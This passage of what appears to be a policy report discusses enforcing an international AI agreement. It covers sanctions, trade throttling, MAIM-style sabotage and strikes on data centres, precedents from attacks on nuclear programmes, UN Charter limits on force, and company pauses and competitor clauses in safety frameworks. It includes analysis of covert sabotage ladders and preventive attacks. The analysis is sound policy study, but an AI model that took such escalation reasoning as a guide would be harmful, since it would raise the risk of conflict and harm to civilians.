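| Trade and financial sanctions | Weeks | Exports, investment and access to banks | Higher prices and retaliation |
| Withdrawing shared benefits | Days | Access to joint research, models or computing | Less contact with the accused |

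International law generally lets one party to a two-party treaty suspend all or part of it if the other commits a serious breach. A partial suspension might allow the compliant party 20,000 extra chips until the violator declares its own extra chips. This would restore the balance without abandoning the agreement, but both parties would then be doing more of what they had agreed was dangerous.

A supply cut doesn't affect chips already in the country, but it can hurt the rest of the state's AI industry. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with that available to Chinese firms. Strict controls on smuggling, remote access and exports of Nvidia's H200 would widen the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the advantage could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how many chips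 China can make itself.

Others doubt that supply cuts achieve much. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba developed very capable models under export controls. Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* adds that hopes of freezing a capability gap have repeatedly proved too optimistic. Supply cuts are probably strongest in their first few years, before the target replaces its suppliers.

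Commercial interests can also delay enforcement. Rhodium Group cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, the chip importer mentioned in the third chapter, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau in charge. Commerce blacklisted the company on 23 November, after months of delay. This was a dispute within one government about one company, whereas an AI agreement would need many governments to act against a country.

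Taking away a violator's shared benefits is easy, but the penalty is often mild. Members of the chemical weapons organisation voted Russia off its executive council for the first time in 2023. The Washington think tank FDD (2024) noted that they had still imposed no consequences for Russia's use of chemical weapons. The penalty would be heavier if an agreement gave members something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, such as access to the best models or to published research.

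### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues judged 34% of 204 sanctions cases at least partly successful in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), the best-known count of sanctions outcomes. The rate was about 50% when the goal was a modest policy change and about 30% when it was a major one, such as reducing the target's military power. Ending a covert AI project would probably count as a major change.

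Even these rates may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition, out of 115 cases, and accepted only five. In most of the others, he thought, force had produced the outcome or the target had never really conceded. But lists of sanctions omit governments that gave in to the threat alone, so such counts miss some of the best results.

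If governments had a 67% chance of finding the covert project in time and sanctions then had a 30% chance of stopping it, the overall chance of stopping it would be about 20%. Sanctions are more useful for deterring a project than for ending one, because a government deciding whether to cheat considers how much they would hurt, even if it expects to endure them.

Sanctions are also slow. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and the nuclear deal followed in July 2015. In that time, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. North Korea continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss how to keep a state from withdrawing.

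### Penalties that start automatically

Sanctions on Iran returned in only 30 days because the deal did not require the Security Council to vote for them. Once a member of the deal complained, the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions. They tried to delay them by six months but got only four of fifteen votes. They then rejected the result as illegal, which weakened the sanctions because China buys most of Iran's oil. An automatic rule can remove the need for a vote, but governments still have to carry out the penalty.

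In an agreement run by the United States and China, this rule would move power from the accused to the accuser. Either country could penalize the other on a pretext and then refuse to stop. Negotiators could discourage this by making the first penalty reversible and requiring the accuser to bear part of it. For example, both countries might have to switch off the same share of their declared chips until inspectors had visited the suspected site.

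Switching off chips would be a substantial penalty for the member state. It has declared 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If 10% of them stood idle, it would lose about $660 million a year in hardware value alone, more than the $600 million price of 20,000 hidden chips. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's declared clusters, as a way to discourage withdrawal. A temporary shutdown would be better for a disputed accusation because the accused could get its chips back if it turned out to be innocent.

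In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that governments agree in advance on triggers for slowing AI development. These might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, considers perfect verification impossible. He wants cheating to be detectable and to carry consequences serious enough that compliance makes sense. Governments would have less to argue about in a crisis if they had already agreed on the triggers and the response. They could still argue about whether a trigger had been met, as they did over the range of Russia's missile.

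### The threat to throttle trade

Sanctions normally come after a breach. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, say the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions before any agreement exists, to encourage a deal that binds both it and China. They argue that China will not accept a slower pace of AI development if this keeps it permanently in second place.

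The threat of trade restrictions works by making refusing a deal worse for China. If China can refuse and keep trading as before, it may prefer to race from behind. Signing becomes more attractive if refusal would reduce its trade and the deal would let it reach the same limit as the United States. The same threat could keep the deal in force, as long as the United States lifted the restrictions when both sides complied and could reimpose them after a breach.

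Unlike a full embargo, a throttle can also be adjusted to the strength of the evidence. The United States imported about $440 billion worth of goods from China in 2024. Cutting those imports by 10% would cost Chinese exporters up to $44 billion a year, many times what the 20,000 chips are worth. But exports to the United States were only a little over 2% of China's economic output, so a government that expected its covert project to win a decisive advantage might accept losing them all.

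The closest thing to a trial of such penalties came in spring 2025, when the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to as much as 145%. China responded with tariffs of 125% and tighter controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. The two countries agreed to a truce in mid-May, about five weeks after the sharpest increases. Penalties that a country can sustain for only a few weeks are unlikely to keep an agreement in force for years.

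### China's leverage and its fear of second place

The most serious practical objection to penalties is that China can retaliate. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that China's rare-earth controls frightened Washington into a détente over technology. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* says China has become less dependent on the American market and is willing to withhold critical minerals and magnets. Duplicating even part of those supply chains would cost the US government hundreds of billions of dollars over many years, according to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, describe China's mineral curbs as a response to American chip controls.

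For overall trade, by contrast, *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) calculates that the United States has the advantage over each of the 79 other economies studied, including China, and that China has it over the remaining 78. But a shortage of one cheap magnet can stop a car factory, so an advantage in overall trade may not help much in a dispute over a few essential materials. The study also finds that neither country concentrates its economic pressure on the partners over which it has the greatest advantage.

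The American record makes the threat less believable. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them, a reversal that Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls a sharp break with earlier policy. In December 2025 Washington announced that it would also license the more powerful H200. In its latest note, Rhodium Group expects American policy to stay muddled, partly because officials fear retaliation. But the same note gives a counterexample. Days before Trump left for the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, his administration closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in foreign data centres, and the summit still took place.

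China's ability to retaliate through its control of minerals has one advantage for enforcement, because an agreement needs a way to punish the United States if it cheats. If each side can hurt the other, both have a reason to comply, provided neither uses its leverage in an unrelated dispute.

Beijing may also see the whole plan as an attempt to hold it back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think American supporters and opponents of a slowdown share the aim of containing China. When an American in Beijing brought up the nuclear cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026).

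The suspicion has some basis. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and others argue for tighter chip controls on the grounds that the United States can slow down only if China does too. An agreement that froze each country's stock of chips while the United States had 6 or 12 times as much computing power as China would make the Chinese fear come true. A common limit on model capability would let China catch up to the limit.

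That concession makes cheating harder to deter because, as Gan found, evenly matched rivals have almost no time to respond to a breach. The only terms China would accept may therefore require much faster detection than the United States would need while it was ahead. Both governments might accept an agreement that let China catch up slowly as inspections improved, if China believed that the United States would keep its promise in the later years.

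### A way back to compliance

A state that has cheated needs a reason to stop. The member state could declare the 20,000 chips, move them to a monitored site, hand over any surviving records and accept extra inspections for several years. In return, the other members would lift their sanctions in stages as inspectors confirmed each step. The original agreement should include this schedule, because governments negotiating it after a breach would be angry and in a hurry.

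Albania provides a modest precedent for leniency. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s but acknowledged only in 2003 that it had 16 tonnes of chemical weapons. It missed its April 2007 deadline for destroying them and finished that July. The other members helped it instead of punishing it. An AI agreement could similarly reduce the penalty for a state that reports missing chips before anyone asks. This would be especially useful in the first year, when registries are bound to contain honest mistakes.

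A government has little to gain by confessing if it expects the other parties to break their promise of relief. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed thousands of centrifuges in exchange for relief from sanctions, and the United States reimposed its sanctions anyway. The other parties could make their promise more believable by releasing frozen money as soon as inspectors confirm each step, since a later administration would find it hard to take the money back.

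Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch it leave the country, but they can't confirm that a state has deleted every copy of a 200 GB model file, and its researchers would still know how they made it. If the covert project had already produced a strong model, the state could return all its chips and still start again from a better position than before. The extra inspections would then have to continue for as long as that model was ahead of what everyone else was allowed to use.

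## Sabotage and military action against a defector

Economic penalties can make a government want to stop, but they don't shut down its hidden chips. If a covert project is close to breakout, other governments may decide to stop it directly by sabotaging its computers or destroying the building that houses them.

### Denial and punishment

Sanctions deter by punishment, which means threatening a government with harm that outweighs what it hopes to gain. Sabotage deters mainly by denial, which means convincing the government that its attempt will fail. If the government ignores these threats, imposing sanctions hurts it but may not stop the project, whereas successful sabotage stops the project at least for a while.

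However, denial is a poor deterrent when an attempt is cheap and success is worth a great deal. Let x be the chance that others find the project and disable it, G the gain from success, and C the cost of trying. A government that fears no other penalty will try if

(1 − x)G > C

so others can deter it only if x is above 1 − C/G. With G = 10 and C = 5, a 50% chance of failure is enough. With G = 1,000 and the same cost, it takes 99.5%. The member state's 20,000 missing H100-equivalents cost about $600 million, which is not much to a government that expects to dominate its rivals. States that rely on sabotage should therefore expect to carry out the threat, perhaps more than once.

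### Deterrence without a treaty

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's AI chief). According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the paper forecasts that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, so they will stop it by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy supply.

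Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Their two main premises are that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, and that AI projects are easy to sabotage because they depend on large, expensive, exposed sites. They think MAIM already describes the situation among the AI powers. Delaney separates this description from the recommendation that governments strengthen MAIM. Someone can expect states to sabotage one another and still think it unwise to encourage them.

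The proposed ladder of escalation starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage that the victim may mistake for a technical fault, open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally physical strikes. To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain the ladder to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspections so that nobody attacks because of a misunderstanding.

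Governments may already be preparing for the middle of the ladder. In March 2026, China's Foreign Ministry responded to reports that the US Department of War was discussing automated reconnaissance of China's power grids with leading AI companies (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). Spokesperson Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. Such reconnaissance could help an attacker cut power to one data centre or to a whole country, and the Chinese government could not know which the United States intended.

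Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* casts doubt on the first premise. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, although Russia has had strong reason to try in Ukraine, and even AGI would have no reliable way into systems isolated from outside networks. If a country with AGI could not leave its enemies defenceless, they would have less reason to risk a war to stop it. The same defences would protect an AI project against sabotage, so this argument weakens the second premise too.

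In a June 2026 RAND paper, Philip Root, a former office director at the US defence research agency DARPA, modelled the race as a multi-stage game. According to a digest by CISS (2026), a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, both countries would gain most from cooperating, but the game usually ends in MAIM because each has an incentive to sabotage the other's hardware and software. This changes only if both recognise that misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI could destroy them both, in which case cooperation to stop the spread can become stable. Fear has the same role here as in the stag hunt in the second chapter.

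### Seeing the project and agreeing on the line

Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be unable to, whereas a nuclear power can retaliate after missiles have landed. The government therefore has to decide based on a forecast, and satellites and spies may provide little evidence for one.

David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the scheme needs changes before it would meet the usual conditions for deterrence. In a standard list of those conditions, Michael Mazarr of RAND writes that a state has to make clear what it wants to prevent and what it will do in response, and that its rival has to believe the state has the means and the will to do it.

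MAIM is weakest on the first point. It forbids an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", which nobody can measure. One could draw the line at AI that carries out AI research by itself, but OpenAI's agents have been getting better at research tasks without crossing any obvious line. Officials in Beijing might see a huge new data centre as a bid for dominance even if the American company building it saw it as a way to serve customers.

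Defenders of MAIM can reply that nuclear powers have lived with vague red lines for decades, and that a government may hold back merely because it suspects it has gone too far. In their 2025 essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja also argue that deterrence is better than the alternatives. This is a reasonable answer to critics who compare MAIM with a perfect treaty. But vagueness is more dangerous under MAIM than in the nuclear case, because a government that misjudges the line can provoke an attack just by continuing ordinary research.

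Large training runs often break down by themselves, as Meta's did, so covert sabotage might pass for an ordinary fault. But a government that thinks it has been unlucky won't learn that its rival is serious. A government that expects sabotage may also blame a rival for an ordinary breakdown and retaliate. More open sabotage deters more, but the victim is also more likely to respond to it.

An AI agreement would help even if the parties ultimately relied on force. If it sets a limit on chips or FLOP, the parties don't have to guess at one another's ambitions. A member state that leaves 20,000 H100-equivalents out of its declaration has broken the agreement, whatever it wanted them for.

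### How much time an attack on chips would buy

Sabotage also has to slow the project down long enough to matter. A researcher who modelled attacks on American and Chinese AI computing found that a single attack destroying 50% to 90% of a country's installed chips would barely change when that country reached superintelligence. Each country adds more computing power every year than the year before, so it would soon make up the loss.

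In the model, an attack on the few factories that make advanced chips causes a peak delay almost ten times as long. Such an attack works best early on, when there is little evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify it. By the time the evidence is strong, the country already has most of the chips it needs. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years in any scenario, even when the attacker destroyed 90% of the new computing power every month.

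The victim's government could also adapt by giving 90% of the surviving chips to the leading AI company, which would nearly cancel the effect of a single attack on both data centres and factories. If only factories were attacked, the same reallocation could leave that company with more computing power than it had before.

The model also suggests that the United States and China may not be equally able to carry out the attacks that MAIM threatens. A serious attack would involve several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country. China would have more targets to destroy than the United States and less ability to reach them, and it would damage its own supply of Nvidia chips. These results cover only attacks on computing and assume that the victim keeps racing and can pay for replacements.

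Replacing chips would be much harder under an agreement that tracks new ones. Suppose other governments disable the member state's hidden site after four years. Under the slow estimate in the sixth chapter, the project would have reached breakout after 4.4 years, at the end of an 11-month training run. If the state needs a year to replace the chips, better methods will have shortened the run to two months by then, so the project finishes only about ten months late. If it needs two years, the delay is about 20 months. The delays would be longer if the state relied on its own experiments to find those methods.

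But the state also has 1.1 million H100-equivalents at declared sites, and could replace everything it lost by seizing 1.8% of them. If it left the agreement and seized them all, a run that would have taken the hidden chips six months in year four would take a little over three days, though real projects would not scale so neatly. The state could leave without being attacked, but an attack would give it a strong reason to do so. Destroying a hidden site therefore achieves little unless the other parties can also keep control of the declared ones.

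### Keeping the conflict small

An attack is a gamble even when the evidence is good. Let q be the probability that the breach is real, s the chance that an attack stops the project, and L the harm this would prevent. Let w be the chance that the attack starts a war, and K the harm the war would do. Leaving out other costs, the attack is worth the risk only if

qsL > wK

If q is 80%, s is 50% and w is 5%, L must be more than one eighth of K to justify an attack. Someone who expects a hidden project to end in human extinction would attack at these odds. If the war might be nuclear, someone who expects the project to give the cheat a military advantage for a few years probably would not. If the attack delays the project by ten months, L is only the value of that delay.

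The time gained by an attack may also be worth less than a delay both sides had agreed to. Afterward, the victim would probably spread its chips out, move them into protected buildings and put its researchers under military control. It would have new reasons to rush and fewer reasons to cooperate on safety.

Threats of force are therefore most believable against weak states and least believable against the United States and China, which have most of the chips. Iran has already attacked data centres in a smaller war, bombing Amazon sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States.

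### The Stokes report

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discussed attacks on Chinese data centres in *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Barack Obama. The paper assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, rather than predicting when it will arrive, and examines how this would affect competition between the United States and China.

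One of its nine recommendations is to rehearse scenarios in which the United States might step in to keep China from building AGI. Others are to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, to develop a better way to track the inputs to AGI, and to create diplomatic channels with allies and with China. Stokes thinks policymakers will have to manage the tension between rivalry and cooperation, since neither is realistic alone.

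Stokes wants the government to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, including strikes on data centres before China reaches AGI. The military options received most of the attention. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez, quotes his warning that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

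At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He compared this to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked back from the science to the policy. He conceded that the government had not for decades been organised to steal technological secrets.

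The report makes a good argument against its own most drastic option. It says that a country that built AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. If that is right, the United States could often wait to see what China did with AGI, and the case for attacking beforehand is weaker. The report also warns that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable", so officials might not know whether they were acting too early or too late.

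William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking Chinese data centres because of how China might later use them would be "the height of recklessness". The Chinese news site Guancha repeated this criticism in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but wrote that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to declare war. It described the targets as civilian infrastructure.

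In a headline introducing the Shanghai AI researcher Peng Jiahao, Kankan News's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) presented the proposal as a sign that the United States was getting anxious. Neither of these media reactions is an official position, but they suggest how American planning for a preventive attack might look to Beijing, even if Washington saw it only as an exercise. Chinese planners could respond by moving AI projects into protected military sites, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

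### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

No government has openly used force to stop another country's AI project, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes.

| Attack | Damage | Estimated delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed a reactor before it began operating | Disputed | Iraq started a secret weapons programme |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor | Apparently permanent | Syria cleared the site and did not retaliate |
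| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–2010 | Malicious software broke about 1,000 centrifuges | From almost nothing to two years | Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium |
| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States badly damaged the main enrichment sites | From a few months to two years | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors |

Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the standard warning against preventive attacks. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack and started one in secret afterwards. The attack forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method, but it also made the government more determined to build a bomb. Iraq was close to being able to build one ten years later, when it lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors.

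Syria is the best counterexample, since there is no sign that it tried to rebuild after Israel's attack. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government to avoid retaliating and probably helped prevent a war. But an attack that nobody acknowledges does little to warn other governments.

The Stuxnet malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached computers at Iran's Natanz plant that were not connected to the internet. Isolation therefore doesn't guarantee safety from sabotage. But Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere, and once researchers had analysed it, Iran could defend itself against the same attack. Two later acts of sabotage at Natanz seem to have hardened Iran's position. After an explosion in July 2020, Iran announced that it would build a replacement hall inside a nearby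 mountain. In April 2021, within days of a power failure that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, higher than it ever had before.

The June 2025 strikes did far more physical damage. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which inspectors had been measuring regularly. Afterwards, they could not confirm where it was. Even a successful attack on buildings can therefore leave other governments knowing less about what remains.

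These cases show that force can delay a programme, usually by months or a few years, and that it sometimes drives the programme into hiding. They don't show how often it does so, because there are few cases, attackers choose targets they expect to be able to destroy, and nobody knows what the governments would have done otherwise. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, and attacking China today would be far more dangerous.

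AI also differs from uranium enrichment in ways that make force less effective. If someone destroys a centrifuge, its owner has to build another, but a government can keep copies of a 200 GB model in several places. A bomb takes about as much enriched uranium now as ten years ago, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given model. Force might work better against AI in one respect, because very few countries can make advanced chips, whereas Iran can make its own centrifuges. A defector might find it hard to replace destroyed chips if the chipmakers belonged to the agreement.

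### Force as part of an agreement

MAIM needs no treaty. The MIRI draft and *Plan A* both use the threat of force to protect one, but in different ways.

| | MAIM | MIRI draft | *Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of force | Stops a rival's bid for dominance | Last step after diplomacy and sanctions | Constant threat to both sides' computing |
| What counts as a provocation | Whatever a rival finds too threatening | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence | An attempt to break the deal and race |
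| Main weakness | No agreed line | Hard to use against a great power | Hidden chips survive |

Under the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, a suspected state would have several chances to clear itself before anyone used force. A writer at MIRI expects leaders who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone to enforce an agreement very aggressively, telling other countries to accept monitoring or lose their AI infrastructure, even if this led to military retaliation. The writer calls this "verification at gunpoint". The threat depends on the other government believing that these leaders are that frightened. A government that doesn't share the fear may think they are bluffing, or that they want to destroy its data centres for commercial reasons.

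AI 2040 says that in *Plan A* the world "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". Each side keeps its computing where the other could destroy it. This discourages open withdrawal, which better inspections cannot prevent, because a state that withdrew could not count on keeping the data centres it built under the deal. Neither side has much reason to strike first, because a rival that lost its data centres would still have its missiles and could destroy the attacker's data centres in return. That would change if armed forces came to depend on AI for their defence, because the first attack might then weaken the response.

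Hidden chips are more dangerous under this arrangement than under an ordinary limit. Suppose the member state cheats, a crisis follows, and the two sides destroy all of each other's declared computing. The member state loses 1.1 million H100-equivalents, worth about $33 billion, but still has 20,000 hidden. These equal only 1.8% of its declared total before the attack, but they are now the only ones either side has. Before leaving their computing exposed, both sides would want good evidence that neither had a large reserve.

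### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Charter allows force if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China can each veto an authorisation, so the Council could not approve an attack on either of them or on a state that either chose to protect.

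Training an AI model is not an armed attack, however dangerous it is. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite a standard from the 1840s, under which the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Using force against a covert project two years from breakout would not meet this standard. Most lawyers reject preventive force against more distant dangers, and the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osirak.

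Supporters of force could argue that this standard is unsuitable for superintelligence, because the last chance to deliberate might come long before any attack. But if each government could decide for itself when a rival's research had become intolerable, the same argument would justify a Chinese attack on American data centres.

A breach of an AI agreement would not make an attack lawful either. States may respond to a broken treaty with countermeasures, such as suspending their own obligations, but countermeasures may not include force. Under Article 103, the Charter also prevails over any conflicting treaty. The Charter's ban on threats is also a problem for MAIM. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that if a use of force would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use it is illegal too. Governments would therefore find it hard to publish a clear escalation ladder, as Hendrycks,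 Schmidt and Wang recommend, without admitting to an unlawful threat.

The law on sabotage is less clear. No general treaty bans espionage, and states disagree about how much damage a cyberattack must do to count as force. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack that would have entitled Iran to defend itself. If fighting broke out, the laws of war would protect a data centre that served only civilians. One that also served the armed forces could be a lawful target, but the attacker would have to weigh the harm to hospitals, banks and other customers.

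The parties could avoid many of these difficulties by agreeing in advance to ways of disabling one another's chips. If a state consented to remote shutdown switches in its own data centres, using them as agreed would not be an attack. A government that later withdrew would probably claim that its consent had ended, so the treaty would have to specify whether the switches stayed in place after withdrawal. The switches would also work only on declared chips, so they could not disable the hidden 20,000.

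## Companies that hold back, and states that stay outside

An agreement between governments binds only the governments that sign it. Private companies build most frontier models, and they will slow down only if they choose to or if their own government makes them. States that refuse to sign and criminal groups have no obligations under the agreement.

### What one company's pause achieves

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company wanted more time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. He calls a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will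 wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one pretraining run postpones dangerous AI by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its other research, so it can keep improving its methods and use them when the run starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

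The estimate counts only the time until dangerous capabilities arrive. It leaves out any improvement in security or alignment, and any effect on other companies. Stealing a strong model could save a covert project years of work, so if the six weeks prevented one theft, they would be worth far more than three days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

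If the leading AI company pauses alone, it delays the frontier by at most the length of its pause or its lead, whichever is shorter. A company with a two-month lead that stops for a year delays the frontier by at most two months, and then a rival is in front. A company in second place can delay the frontier only by influencing others. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is".

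Amodei answers that influence matters a great deal. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field.

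Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. The recruiting story is also Amodei's own account. It is plausible for practices that cost little, such as publishing test results, but a rival that copied a long pause would lose revenue and perhaps its position. In 2023 an open letter asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

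### What a waiting period would buy

Amodei also wants a law that makes developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. In the table, the first two columns of delays come from Lifland. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same project's model.

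| Wait | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

Each new model has to go through a wait, so the waits add up, but not by much, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In the figures for the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

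In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would not gain that much time. Lifland thinks even two years would be too few. He also thinks the slowdown probably has to be international, because it needs to last much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely.

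### Clauses that let companies follow a rival

Companies set out when they would hold back a model in documents called safety frameworks. The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 all had a way out if competitors went ahead:

- OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".
- Anthropic wrote that if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.
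- Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Companies often revise their safety policies. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, partly because it saw little use in stopping if other developers continued.

A clause that lets a company drop an expensive safeguard once its rivals have dropped it is reasonable by itself, since a company that keeps the safeguard alone may protect nobody. But when several companies have such clauses, one company's release can lead all of them to drop the safeguard. Suppose that A, one of five developers, has made no promise and releases a model without the safeguard. B will drop it once one rival has, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. All five end up without it,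 although four had promised to keep it and only A wanted to drop it. If B had waited for a second rival to drop it, B, C, D and E would all have kept it.

OpenAI limited its clause by promising to confirm that the risk had changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Safeguards would then weaken more slowly, but if every company followed the same rule, they could still settle just above those of the least careful developer. A company also can't inspect its rivals, so it might weaken its safeguards because of a rumour.

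In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Under a conditional pledge like this, a company goes ahead until it learns that its rivals have stopped, whereas a competitor clause has it hold back until it learns that a rival has gone ahead. The pledge protects a company from stopping alone, but it takes effect only if verification works and nearly everyone joins. If each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of verifiably pausing, there would be only a 41% chance that all four would do so.

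### What a government can add

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Several people in the industry have asked for more. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Amodei has suggested an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could test models and halt a dangerous release, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a body to review models before launch. OpenAI said in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer,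 2026).

| Remedy | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge | Lets a company stop without stopping alone | Needs verification, and the company can withdraw it |
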